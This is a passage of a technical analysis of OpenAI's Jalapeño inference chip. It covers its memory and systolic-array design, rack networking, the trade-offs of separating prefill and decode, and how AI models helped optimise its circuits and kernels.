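1. Before any requests arrive, software stores part of the matrix in each slice's memory.
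2. The chip sends the token's current data to the slices. DeepSeek R1 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each.
3. Each slice reads its own weights and calculates a partial result.
4. The collective network combines the partial results and delivers them to the slices that need them for the next step.

When the model is split across 8 chips, each chip reads about 40 megabytes of weights per layer. Those weights can stay in their slice, and only kilobytes of results cross the chip. Shan and colleagues attribute large power savings to the simpler network and memory system.

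This only works if software puts the data in the right places, whereas a GPU's hardware spreads data across the memory automatically. One expert in DeepSeek R1 has about 44 million weights, or 23 megabytes in MXFP4. The chip could read the expert in 1.5 microseconds if OpenAI spread it evenly over all 64 slices, but would need 97 microseconds if the whole expert were in one slice. That is longer than four complete layers take now, and the other slices would have to wait.

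Language models suit this approach because they repeat the same operations in the same order for each token. Shan and colleagues point out that careful placement of the weights and KV caches limits communication to a few known patterns, and the chip can calculate while messages travel. A program with unpredictable memory access would use the slower general network more often and gain less.

### The matrix engine

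Each group of cores has a matrix engine for the large multiplications, a vector unit for operations on lists of numbers, and a scalar unit for control and single calculations. TechInsights infers from OpenAI's patents that the matrix engine is a weight-stationary systolic array, and Shan and colleagues describe it the same way. Google's TPUs use the same kind of engine.

A systolic array is a grid of simple cells, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. In a weight-stationary array, each cell holds one weight while the input data moves past it, as SemiAnalysis' *Systolic array* explains. The following example uses a four-cell grid with weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The inputs are 5 for the top row and 6 for the bottom row.

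1. In the first clock cycle, the 5 enters the top-left cell. The cell calculates 5 × 1 = 5 and passes the result down.
2. In the second cycle, the 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which calculates 6 × 3 + 5 = 23. This is the first finished output. Meanwhile, the original 5 has moved right, and the top-right cell calculates 5 × 2 = 10 and passes that down.
3. In the third cycle, the 6 reaches the bottom-right cell, which calculates 6 × 4 + 10 = 34. This is the second output.

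The array never writes the partial sums 5 and 10 to memory. The next token's inputs can follow one cycle behind, so the array can reuse the same four weights for a long stream of tokens.

Keeping weights in place saves a lot of energy in prefill, when thousands of tokens pass each weight, but very little when the chip serves one user. TechInsights links this saving to the billions of times that a model reuses its weights, but the weights don't stay in the array from one output token to the next. At 1.70 gigahertz, 13.4 petaflops correspond to about 3.9 million cells, while each of 8 chips has to process about 4.6 billion weights per token on DeepSeek R1, so the array has to replace its contents more than 1,000 times per token.

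Large arrays also work poorly with small batches because data needs time to cross them. A square array with *s* cells on each side takes *n* + 2*s* − 2 cycles to process *n* tokens, and each cell works for only *n* of those cycles. The table compares one array of 256 × 256 cells, the size used in recent TPUs, with a hypothetical array of 32 × 32. Sixty-four of the small arrays have as many cells as the large one. Real chips can do better by starting on the next block of weights before finishing the previous one.

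| Tokens in the batch | Cells busy in a 256 × 256 array | Cells busy in a 32 × 32 array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 3% | 21% |
| 256 | 33% | 81% |
| 4,096 | 89% | 99% |

With one user, idle cells matter less than the time it takes to cross the array. At 1.70 gigahertz, a token takes 0.30 microseconds to cross the large array and 0.04 microseconds to cross the small one. If each layer of DeepSeek R1 had eight multiplications that had to run one after another, the smaller array would save about 0.13 milliseconds per token. Jalapeño's faster memory saves only slightly more time than that over the GB300.

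Small arrays also waste less space on matrices that don't fit them evenly. A TPU fills the unused part with zeros, so SemiAnalysis calculates that attention with 128 numbers per head can use at most half of a 256-wide array. Splitting a model across more chips makes the problem worse. Each expert in DeepSeek R1 has an inner width of 2,048, so dividing it evenly among 32 chips gives each a strip 64 wide. That strip would fill only a quarter of a 256-wide array but would fit exactly into two 32-wide arrays.

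Shan and colleagues say that Jalapeño supports smaller matrix shapes than TPUs, and they expect fewer sudden drops in speed when a model has awkward dimensions. They don't specify how small the shapes can be, so it is unclear how large the benefit is.

### Cores that work ahead

Most AI accelerators have a scratchpad, a small local memory that the program manages itself. The program requests a block of data, waits at a barrier until it arrives, and then calculates. Each barrier adds a short delay, which is harder to hide when the calculation is small.

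Jalapeño's cores instead have an L1 cache, a small local memory that the hardware manages, and can execute instructions out of order. If one instruction is waiting for data, the core can run a later one whose data is ready. Ordinary computer processors have worked this way for decades. Shan and colleagues consider it a large departure from other accelerators and say it helps Jalapeño avoid the barrier delays.

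To keep such a core busy, the chip has to prefetch data, which means requesting it before the core needs it. To use its full bandwidth, the chip must keep an amount of data in transit equal to bandwidth times delay. If a read from HBM takes 0.5 microseconds, a typical order of magnitude, that is about 7.7 megabytes for Jalapeño, or 120 kilobytes per slice. The core has to wait if a request goes out too late, but data requested too early may push something useful out of the cache or be pushed out itself before the core uses it.

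During decode, the chip can easily prefetch many of the weights because their order is known in advance. The expert weights are an exception. The experts a token needs are determined only when the chip reaches that part of the layer, so it can't safely request their weights earlier. In DeepSeek R1, the selected experts make up more than half of the weights used per token.

Both TechInsights and Shan and colleagues see caching and prefetching as making timing less predictable. A programmer using a scratchpad decides when each transfer starts and can work out when it will finish, but with a cache and prefetching, the timing also depends on what else is in the cache and on the memory path. OpenAI calls the chip a "clear, predictable programming target", which is compatible with this view because OpenAI is referring to the explicit placement of data and communication between cores. A programmer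 can know exactly where a weight is stored without knowing in which cycle it will reach the core.

OpenAI addresses this by testing many versions of each kernel and keeping the fastest, a job it gives largely to Codex. Shan and colleagues warn that real kernels may still fall short of the hardware's theoretical limits. The gap between 700 and 6,300 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 leaves plenty of room for improvement, but much of that gap may come from communication between chips, which better prefetching can't remove.

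## How do 128 chips work as one system?

The 128 Jalapeños in a rack share a fast network, so software can divide one model among many of them. Kimi K2.5's 500 gigabytes of weights would fit in the memory of three chips, but every extra chip adds memory bandwidth and room for more users' KV caches. The largest split that Shan and colleagues describe uses 32 chips, so it is still unclear how well one model would run on all 128.

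### Two ways to divide a model

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. With eight chips, each chip holds an eighth of every matrix and computes a partial result for every token. The chips then exchange and add their partial results, and none can start the next step until it has the sum. A common arrangement needs two of these exchanges per layer, one after attention and one after the experts. For DeepSeek R1's 61 layers, that is 122 exchanges for each output token.

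In decode, one token's data takes up about 14 kilobytes, which a Jalapeño can send to other chips in its rack in 0.02 microseconds. The fixed delay of each exchange matters far more. If it were 2 microseconds, the 122 exchanges would add 0.24 milliseconds, a sixth of Jalapeño's 1.43 milliseconds per token. zartbot therefore counts network delay, along with memory bandwidth, as a possible main limit on decode. In prefill, the same message for an 8,000-token prompt is 115 megabytes and takes at least 0.19 milliseconds to send. Bandwidth is then the limit, but the chips can hide much of the transfer time by calculating on one part of the prompt while they send data for another.

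Fixed delays also limit the benefit of splitting a model across more chips for a single user. Going from 8 chips to 32 cuts the time spent reading DeepSeek R1's weights by about 0.12 milliseconds per token, but one extra microsecond per exchange would cancel that gain. With many users, the gain is much larger.

Expert parallelism leaves each expert whole and places different experts on different chips. The system sends each token's data to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and the chips send their results back. The traffic comes in bursts, and its destinations change with every token. If many tokens need the same expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait.

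The advantage is that one copy of an expert can serve users from the whole group of chips. DeepSeek R1 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so each expert receives on average one in 32 of the tokens in a batch. With 50 users, that is fewer than two tokens per decode step, so the chip reads millions of weights to do very little work. Arithmetic becomes Jalapeño's limit at about 230 tokens per expert, which would take about 7,400 users. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that models using a smaller share of their experts per token need larger batches.

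Operators can combine the two methods. OpenAI used tensor parallelism to run large models on 8 and 32 chips, and expert parallelism to run GPT-OSS 120B for many users on 8 chips.

### The racks and the network

A Jalapeño system fills two racks. One holds 16 trays with eight chips each, plus eight trays of network switches. The other holds 16 host computers, each with two AMD processors. Eight cables connect each host to its own chip tray.

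Each chip has 32 network links, each carrying 200 gigabits per second in each direction. Twenty-four of them form the chip's connection to the local domain, the network inside the rack, with a combined speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The other eight connect it to the global domain, which joins up to 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, at 200 gigabytes per second per chip. According to Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report, the local network is for tensor-parallel traffic and the global network is for expert-parallel traffic, and OpenAI designed both for low latency.

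Six of the switch trays serve the local domain. Each contains one Tomahawk 6, a Broadcom switch chip that handles 102.4 terabits per second. Every Jalapeño connects to all six through copper cables at the back of the rack, so any two chips in the rack are one switch apart. Splitting a model over four trays instead of keeping it on one therefore doesn't lengthen the path between its chips. Together, the six switches handle 614.4 terabits per second, which exactly matches the total for 128 chips at 4.8 terabits per second each.

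The remaining two switch trays connect to other racks. Shan and colleagues think each contains two Tomahawk 6 chips. That count fits if the links leaving the rack have the same total capacity as the links from its chips. The 128 chips send 204.8 terabits per second into the global switches, and the outgoing links would need the same capacity. Four Tomahawk 6 chips provide exactly the combined 409.6 terabits per second.

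They also think the optical cables pass through optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. An operator could use these switches to regroup racks without moving cables. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI describes the network as a "half-flattened" two-level Clos network. A Clos network connects devices through layers of switches, with several routes between any two devices.

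| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| Domains of 128 and 2,048 chips, at 600 and 200 GB/s per chip | OpenAI's talk |
| Ethernet, Tomahawk 6 switches, two-level Clos network | OpenAI's talk |
| Contents of the two racks, six local and two global switch trays, copper cabling | Shan and colleagues' description |
| Two switch chips in each global tray | Shan and colleagues' inference |
| Optical circuit switches in every rack | Shan and colleagues' inference |

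Shan and colleagues describe the global domain as "rail-only", with eight rails. In such a network, each chip connects directly only to chips on its own rail in other racks. Each rail would have 256 chips, which fits one chip from every tray. A message to a chip on another rail would normally also have to cross one rack's local network. This design uses fewer switches but adds delay when messages change rails, so it suits traffic that stays on one rail better than traffic between arbitrary chips.

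Google's TPUs instead use a torus, a layout in which each chip connects directly to its neighbors. *RailX* (2025), which proposes a network design for training, describes the torus as well suited to tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different chips. Expert parallelism fits it less well because a token's data may have to pass through many chips to reach its experts. Jalapeño's local network avoids that problem but needs six large switches per rack.

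The global domain is mostly meant for future models. Shan and colleagues put the network at only about 10% of the system's cost and expect it to help with models of 10 to 20 trillion weights or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. A single rack has about 29.7 terabytes of HBM. A model with 20 trillion weights in MXFP4 would take up 10.6 terabytes, leaving about 19 for KV caches. At DeepSeek R1's roughly 70 kilobytes per token, a context of 4 million tokens needs about 280 gigabytes, which is more than one chip's memory. The rack could hold fewer than 70 users with contexts that long, so an operator with more of them would want to spread the model over several racks.

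### Why many operators separate prefill and decode

OpenAI runs prefill, decode and the draft model for speculative decoding on the same chips, while many operators use separate pools for prefill and decode. This surprised Shan and colleagues, because Nvidia and AMD systems gain a lot from separate pools even when all the chips are of the same type.

Separate pools prevent long prompts from holding up other users' answers. Suppose a prompt takes 0.2 seconds to prefill on chips that normally produce a token for every user every 1.43 milliseconds. If the chips process the prompt in one go, everyone else's answer falls about 140 tokens behind. *PolyServe* (2025) describes the usual remedy for a shared pool, called chunked prefill. In each step, the system first handles the next token of every current user, then fills the remaining room with a piece of the new prompt. *DualScale* (2026) points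 out that the size of the pieces is hard to choose. Large pieces slow each step for current users, and small ones delay the new user's first token.

An operator can also tune each pool for its own phase. According to *Crossflow*, a study from Meta (Xu, Ardestani and colleagues, 2026), the pools can split the model differently, use different batch sizes and even run on different kinds of chip. Nvidia's coming systems go further by dividing decode itself between two kinds of chip. Rubin GPUs will handle prefill and the attention part of decode, and Groq chips will handle the rest of decode.

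Estimates of the benefit of separate pools vary widely. In simulations at equal power, Forys and colleagues found that separate pools raised throughput by up to 82% on agent traffic and 29% on chat. They found a benefit only when prefill made up a large share of the work, and their chip model leaves out queueing and kernel launch delays. *PEARL* (2026) reports much smaller differences, measured on GPUs running a coding agent during training. Separate pools were 9.7% faster at a batch size of 32, but a shared pool was 6.1% faster at 96.

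### What separate pools cost

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to keep the KV cache in place. The time this saves over sending the cache to a separate decode pool depends on the model and prompt length. The table assumes a single network link of 400 gigabits per second.

| Model and prompt | KV cache | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens | 0.6 GB | 0.01 s |
| DeepSeek R1, 142,000 tokens | 10 GB | 0.2 s |
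| Llama 3 70B, 128,000 tokens | 43 GB | 0.9 s |

For the requests in OpenAI's benchmark, the transfer would add less than 1% to Jalapeño's 1.65 seconds on DeepSeek R1. It becomes a serious delay for long prompts, especially on models that don't compress the cache. Software can hide part of that delay. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) mentions systems that send each layer's cache while the chips work on later layers. The transfer still uses energy and network capacity, and a failed link can interrupt a request that would otherwise have stayed in one place.

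Speculative decoding raises a similar problem. The draft model and the large model take turns, so putting them on different chips adds a network round trip to every turn. Shan and colleagues warn that this can cancel out the time that drafting saves. The loss should be smaller on a fast network. A 100-microsecond round trip would add 7% to a 1.43-millisecond pass of the large model. Deciding how many chips to give the draft model is harder. If the large model starts rejecting more of the proposed tokens, the same answer needs more drafting and checking but the same amount of prefill.

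The mix of prefill and decode also changes for simpler reasons, such as longer prompts or shorter answers. Xu and colleagues measured the ratio of uncached prompt tokens to output tokens in a large fleet. In one of the four uses they studied, the ratio, measured every minute for a day, peaked at 4.7 times its mean. In a public record of agent traffic, the highest hourly ratio on a typical day was 24.5 times the lowest. Time of day explained little of this variation, so it is hard to plan for.

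An operator can give each pool enough chips for nearly all of its peaks, but then some chips sit idle whenever the mix changes. Xu and colleagues calculate that 11 to 18% of capacity would go unused if each pool were large enough to meet its demand 95% of the time. With smaller pools, requests queue for one pool while the other has idle chips.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical system of 12 identical chips, each chip can prefill 40,000 tokens per second or decode 2,000. The operator assigns six chips to each phase, which is the right split for the morning's requests. At midday, users start sending longer documents, and in the evening they send shorter prompts and want longer answers. A chip-second is one second of work by one chip.

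| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt tokens per request | 8,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Output tokens per request | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Prefill work per request (chip-seconds) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Decode work per request (chip-seconds) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Most requests per second, two pools of 6 | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Bottleneck | None | Prefill pool | Decode pool |
| Idle share of the other pool | None | 50% | 80% |
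| Most requests per second, one pool of 12 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

At midday, each request needs 0.4 chip-seconds of prefill, so the six prefill chips can start only 15 requests per second, while the decode pool could finish 30. In the evening, the decode pool is the bottleneck and most of the prefill pool is idle. The shared pool handles a third more requests than the separate pools at midday and two thirds more in the evening.

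The example assumes that chips work equally well in either arrangement. If separate pools made every chip 10% faster, close to the best result in *PEARL*, they would do better than the other arrangement in the morning but still do worse at midday and in the evening. They would need a gain of 33% to match it at midday and 67% in the evening. The largest gain in Forys and colleagues' simulations would be enough for both, but it came from prefill-heavy agent traffic, which is very different from the evening's requests.

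The operator could also move chips between pools. Eight chips for prefill and four for decode would handle 20 requests per second at midday, as many as the shared pool. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, restarting a small cluster with a new split took 11 minutes for GPT-OSS 120B and over 17 for the larger GLM-5.2, which is acceptable if the workload changes for a whole afternoon but too slow if it changes for only a minute.

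Crossflow, a system by Xu and colleagues, is a compromise that keeps two pools but lets decode chips do some prefill when they have time to spare. At midday in the example, the three idle decode chips could help with prompts. In the evening Crossflow would not help, because the idle chips are in the prefill pool, so Xu and colleagues suggest keeping that pool small and giving the spare capacity to decode. On GB300 servers, Crossflow raised average throughput by 16 to 17% over fixed pools. It therefore recovers much of the capacity that OpenAI argues is lost, though Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a single shared pool.

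### When separate pools still win

Running prefill and decode on one shared pool wastes capacity inside each chip. Every Jalapeño needs enough arithmetic for prefill and enough memory bandwidth for decode, but it rarely uses both fully at once. Switching off idle blocks saves power, but OpenAI still pays for them. A company with enough steady traffic could buy cheaper chips for each phase and keep both kinds busy. Shan and colleagues accept that separate pools can work better when demand is large, stable and predictable, particularly on GPUs that need large batches to run efficiently.

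How much separate pools help also depends on the ratio of prompt tokens to output tokens. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) cites advice from Nvidia to separate prefill and decode when requests have more than eight prompt tokens per output token and the network is fast. It also describes a commercial service with a median ratio of about 70. In agent traffic, AgentX's median request has 320 prompt tokens per output token, but if the cache already holds 96% of the prompt, only about 13 of those 320 need prefill. Separate pools may still help with such traffic, but by less than the prompt length suggests.

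In OpenAI's benchmark the ratio stays close to eight, so an operator with separate pools only has to tune the split once. Jalapeño got its results without separate pools, and the benchmark didn't measure how well it adapts to a changing mix.

OpenAI's case is strongest against buying different chips for prefill and decode, because the operator then has to keep the chosen ratio for years. It is weaker against separate pools of identical chips, which software can reassign in minutes. Since all Jalapeños are the same, OpenAI could still reserve some for prefill if part of its traffic proved steady enough.

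## How did AI help to design and program the chip?

OpenAI used its models to shrink Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits and to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on the chip. OpenAI estimates that the new circuits take up about 10% less cell area in the matrix unit and 13% less in the vector unit. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The time AI saved on the whole project is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI also had skilled staff, plenty of money and Broadcom's experience.

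### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says its team took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends a finished chip design for manufacture. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's count therefore starts around February 2025, probably after about seven months of hiring, research and planning.

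"Initial design" is a loose term, though. Shan and colleagues and Peddie's *OpenAI's Jalapeño* both date the start of design work to mid-2024. In early 2025, TechSpot reported that Ho's team of 40 had been working with Broadcom and that Reuters expected the design to go to the manufacturer TSMC within months. If so, the team already had much of a design when OpenAI's nine months began, though not necessarily the one it eventually sent to TSMC.

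| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Early 2025 | The nine months begin, and OpenAI starts using its models on the circuits |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start running the first chips in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the benchmark results |

In June, OpenAI said it believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance ASIC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, such a chip typically takes one and a half to two years. Nine months is half the low end of that range, but 16 months is only slightly below it. Whether this is a record therefore depends on how much early work other companies include in their counts.

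Tom's Hardware also attributes some of the development speed to Broadcom's extensive reuse of existing circuits. A large chip needs many parts that differ little from one customer to the next, such as memory interfaces and high-speed network links. These are slow to develop because their electrical behavior is hard to predict, so companies often make test chips before relying on a new version. A proven part only has to be fitted into the new design. The reused parts in Jalapeño are most likely its 32 network links and its connections to the HBM and the host processor. Reuse left the team more time for the parts that make Jalapeño unusual, including its cores and the way they share memory.

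### How a model can shrink a circuit

Engineers describe circuits in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what a chip calculates in each clock cycle and which results it stores in registers for the next one. A synthesis tool converts the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. The tool can simplify the logic between registers, but it mostly keeps the registers and the order of calculation that the engineer chose. A language model can change both by rewriting the RTL.

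OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025 and described the work in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November 2026. Two Chinese news sites disagree about which model it used first, though both candidates are weak by current standards. Leiphone's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, the more detailed account, names o3-mini, while ifeng's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) names GPT-4o.

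The models tried different logic for the same operation, moved calculations between clock cycles, let operations share hardware and reduced the data stored between cycles. In the vector unit, they redesigned circuits for adding, multiplying and converting floating-point numbers. In the matrix unit, they worked on low-precision dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add the results.

Leiphone uses a dot product of 16 pairs of eight-bit whole numbers to show why the arrangement of adders matters. Adding the 16 products takes 15 adders, whether they are arranged in a chain or a tree. The tree is much faster because it adds neighboring products in parallel, then adds the sums in pairs, and finishes after four levels, while each addition in a chain has to wait for the one before.

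The designer also has to decide where to store intermediate results. Each product has 16 bits, and each level of the tree halves the number of values but adds one bit to each.

| Position of the registers | Bits to store | Levels of addition still to do |
|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 × 16 = 256 | 4 |
| After the first level | 8 × 17 = 136 | 3 |
| After the second level | 4 × 18 = 72 | 2 |
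| After the third level | 2 × 19 = 38 | 1 |

Moving the registers later saves space, but the circuit then has to do more work before the results reach them. At Jalapeño's 1.70 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 0.59 nanoseconds. If the multiplications and the first additions take longer than that, the circuit needs a slower clock or another set of registers.

Other changes trade area for speed. In one example from *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026), a rewritten adder reduced the longest chain of logic in part of a processor from 65 levels to 45. The new carry-select adder calculates the upper digits twice, once with a carry from the lower digits and once without, and picks the right answer when the carry arrives. This saves time but needs extra adders.

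### How engineers check and score a new circuit

A smaller circuit is useless if it gives a wrong answer once in a trillion calculations, and testing alone can't rule that out. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 quintillion possible combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Engineers use equivalence checking, in which a tool proves mathematically that the old and new circuits behave identically for every permitted input.

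If only the logic between registers has changed, the tool can compare the two versions piece by piece. If the registers have moved, the circuits store different intermediate values, so the tool has to check whole sequences of inputs. It starts both circuits from a reset and tries to prove that their outputs always match at the permitted times. Sometimes there are too many possible states for the tool to finish, and the result is inconclusive.

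Leiphone describes a fault that simple arithmetic tests would miss. If an AI model removes a set of registers that seems unnecessary, the circuit still works as long as results flow out steadily. But if the next part of the chip pauses while new inputs keep arriving, the circuit no longer has those registers to hold the waiting result and may overwrite it. Speeding up a multiplier can also cause problems. If it finishes in one cycle but the surrounding circuits are timed for two, engineers have to change those circuits too.

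A correct circuit then gets scores for area, timing and power. Area is the total size of its standard cells. Timing depends on the slowest path between two registers, which must fit into one clock cycle. The power estimate depends largely on how often signals switch and how many registers the clock drives. These scores can change when software places the cells and connects them with wires. For example, two operations that share an adder need fewer cells, but the wires carrying their data may be longer and slower.

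According to Leiphone, OpenAI has confirmed that in its work with AMD, a model rewrites the RTL, and Synopsys's chip-design software checks the new version's behavior and estimates its area, timing and power. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which equivalence checks it used or how many versions it tried. The procedure for Jalapeño was probably similar, since chip companies routinely run such checks before tape-out.

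### How much smaller the circuits became

| Part of Jalapeño | Reduction in standard-cell area | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About 15% | One clock cycle instead of two |
| One adder | About 15% | Two cycles, as before |
| Whole vector unit | About 13% | Not given |
| Whole matrix unit | About 10% | Not given |

ifeng reports that tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but the reduction in area is still an estimate, because OpenAI never manufactured the chip with the old ones.

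In August, Shan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a smaller reduction for the vector unit, 8%, and a 10% reduction for the matrix engine. The two vector figures probably measure different things. The November figure counts only standard cells, while a finished unit also contains blocks of memory and space for wiring. If standard cells filled about 60% of the vector unit, a 13% cut in their area would shrink the whole unit by about 8%. The matrix engine consists mostly of arithmetic circuits, so its two figures would be closer. Alternatively, OpenAI may have revised its estimate.

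OpenAI says the smaller circuits let it fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. A 10% reduction leaves room for at most 11% more matrix hardware in the same area. That gain is worthwhile on a die already as large as the factory can print, but it can't explain most of Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times over the GB300 in work per watt. The faster multiplier contributes even less to the chip's short response times, because it saves 0.59 nanoseconds per result and one layer of DeepSeek R1 takes about 23 microseconds.

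OpenAI has since applied the method to AMD's chips. Leiphone reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area, but only on parts of a flagship GPU that engineers had refined for years. The published figures don't show how much each of the three improved. The companies made about a year's worth of normal design progress in under five months, and AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

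Research outside OpenAI also suggests that models can improve circuits that experts have already tuned. In *Alpha-RTL* (2026), researchers connected a language model to synthesis tools and trained it further on the results as it worked. The model improved on the well-tuned production version of a floating-point unit in the XuanTie C910, an industrial processor.

In the November paper, OpenAI also tested how well its models could redesign two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Some runs started from the existing RTL and others from a written specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it completed per cycle and its estimated clock speed. Over 9,881 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors.

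The models generally did better when they worked from the specification, probably because they didn't have to preserve the structure of the old design. But the task was easier in some ways than commercial chip design. The area limit was generous, the specification could leave out some of the original processor's features, and OpenAI didn't check the timing after layout.

### Gluon and explicit data layouts

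OpenAI's engineers program Jalapeño in Gluon, a language OpenAI built on top of Triton, its earlier language for GPU kernels. In both, a programmer writes one program, and many copies of it run at once on different parts of the data. Triton decides many hardware details automatically, while Gluon leaves more of them to the programmer, including the layout, which specifies where each number in a matrix is stored.

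Suppose four cores share a matrix with four rows and four columns. One layout gives each core a row, and another gives each core a column. If one kernel stores its results by row and the next needs them by column, 12 of the 16 numbers have to move to a different core, but none have to move if both kernels use the same layout. Moving data takes time and energy, so a fast program needs layouts that suit several consecutive operations.

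OpenAI developed a mathematical system called Linear Layouts for this purpose. It describes a layout as a set of operations on the binary digits of a number's row and column. Software can then work out how to convert one layout into another and prove that every number ends up in the right place. A programmer or a model can try a new layout without writing all the data transfers by hand.

This matters more on Jalapeño than on a GPU because each slice of cores works best with data in its own part of the HBM. Each copy of a Gluon program on Jalapeño also stays on its core. Shan and colleagues infer that the programmer decides which work each core handles, whereas on a GPU the hardware often decides. OpenAI argues that this predictable structure makes parallel programming easier for AI. That is plausible, since the important choices are visible in the code, where a model can change them one at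 a time.

### How a model speeds up a kernel

OpenAI hasn't published its method for improving kernels step by step, but the tools that Shan and colleagues describe fit the following loop:

1. An engineer or a model writes a simple kernel that gives correct results but runs slowly.
2. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrites it. It might change the layout, request data earlier or combine two operations.
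3. Automatic checks compare the new kernel's results with the correct ones. A separate tool, called a sanitizer, detects hidden programming errors, such as incorrect use of memory.
4. The new kernel runs in a simulator or on the chip, which shows how long it takes.
5. Codex keeps the new version if it is correct and faster. A trace, which records when each core was working or waiting, suggests what to change next.

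OpenAI's simulator, chilisim, predicts the real chip's speed to within 5%. That is accurate enough to reject poor ideas without using one of the few laboratory chips, but not always accurate enough to choose between two versions whose speeds differ by only a few percent. Tracing was limited on A0, the version of the chip in the benchmark, and is much better on B0, its successor.

The checks for kernels are weaker than those for circuits. A fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so its results may differ slightly from the original's and still be acceptable. Engineers have to decide how large a difference to allow, and they can test only a sample of inputs, so they could miss an occasional error. This is a good reason to test the whole model as well, as OpenAI did with grade-school math problems.

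OpenAI reports that AI-written versions of selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing versions by human experts. The whole model speeds up by less because it also spends time on other work, such as the remaining kernels and communication between chips. The overall gain is

speedup of the model = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

where *p* is the share of the original running time spent in the rewritten blocks and *s* is the speedup of those blocks. OpenAI hasn't published *p*, so the shares in the table are only examples.

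| Share of the original time in the rewritten blocks | Whole model if the blocks run 1.5 times as fast | Whole model if they run 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.11× | 1.15× |
| 60% | 1.25× | 1.36× |
| 90% | 1.43× | 1.67× |

OpenAI also chose which blocks to report and may have chosen the ones that improved most. Jalapeño had been running for only about three months, so the experts had had little time to tune their kernels on the real chip. The human versions used for comparison were therefore probably further from their best than a mature Nvidia kernel would be.

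### Three models in two months

OpenAI's team used Codex with a model it calls GPT-Astra to get the three unplanned benchmark models running well within two months. The work on DeepSeek R1 is the strongest evidence of what the AI could do. Human experts had already written kernels for parts of GPT-OSS, but OpenAI had none for DeepSeek's form of attention. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote those kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Kimi K2.5 uses the same form of attention, so much of the work on DeepSeek probably carried over.

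Early in the project, engineers were closely involved in writing each kernel, but Codex worked more independently as OpenAI started using a larger internal version of it. The kernel engineers also contributed indirectly, because Codex relied on the language, checks and simulator that OpenAI had built.

### What this means for CUDA

A company that switches from Nvidia to another chip has to replace the CUDA libraries it uses, and the few experts who can write fast kernels normally need a long time to do it. Shan and colleagues write that this advantage for Nvidia is "potentially dead" because OpenAI can get new models running so quickly.

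Jalapeño's results support the narrower conclusion that AI has made leaving CUDA much cheaper for a company that runs a few models at very large scale. Such a company needs perhaps a few dozen excellent kernels, and it can check each one carefully. OpenAI was also unusually well placed to write them because it designed the chip and the language, and had a version of Codex that other companies couldn't use.

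Nvidia's customers run a much wider range of programs, including training and scientific simulations. Jalapeño can also do more than run language models, since OpenAI has used Codex to run the video game *Doom* and a simulation of flowing liquid on it. But getting a program to run is much easier than making it run efficiently. Nvidia's engineers can also use AI to write better CUDA kernels, which would help Nvidia keep its lead in speed even as switching becomes easier.

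### How much did AI speed up the project?

The evidence is strongest for individual circuits and kernels, because OpenAI could compare the AI's version with a human one. There is no such comparison for the nine-month schedule, because nobody designed a similar chip with the same team, budget and partner but without AI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how much the models shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us", as All About Circuits reports. His account of the circuit work in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* suggests a more modest saving, since he describes improvements that would have taken human designers weeks to find. Several such savings could add up to months if they came in sequence, but a team works on many circuits at once. Finding an improvement sooner shortens the project only if the rest of the team would otherwise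 have had to wait for it.

The models available in 2025 were also much weaker than those OpenAI used for the kernels in 2026, so AI probably contributed more to the rapid progress after the chips arrived than to the nine months before tape-out. In that earlier period, Broadcom's reuse of proven circuits could easily have saved more time than AI did.

Shan and colleagues see the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, practical design choices and exceptional team. They note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer with little success, so money and time alone aren't enough. The comparison doesn't show that AI made the difference, because the companies' teams and designs also differ in many other ways. Even if OpenAI develops its second generation faster, it will be hard to tell why, because the company will have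 both better models and a more experienced team.

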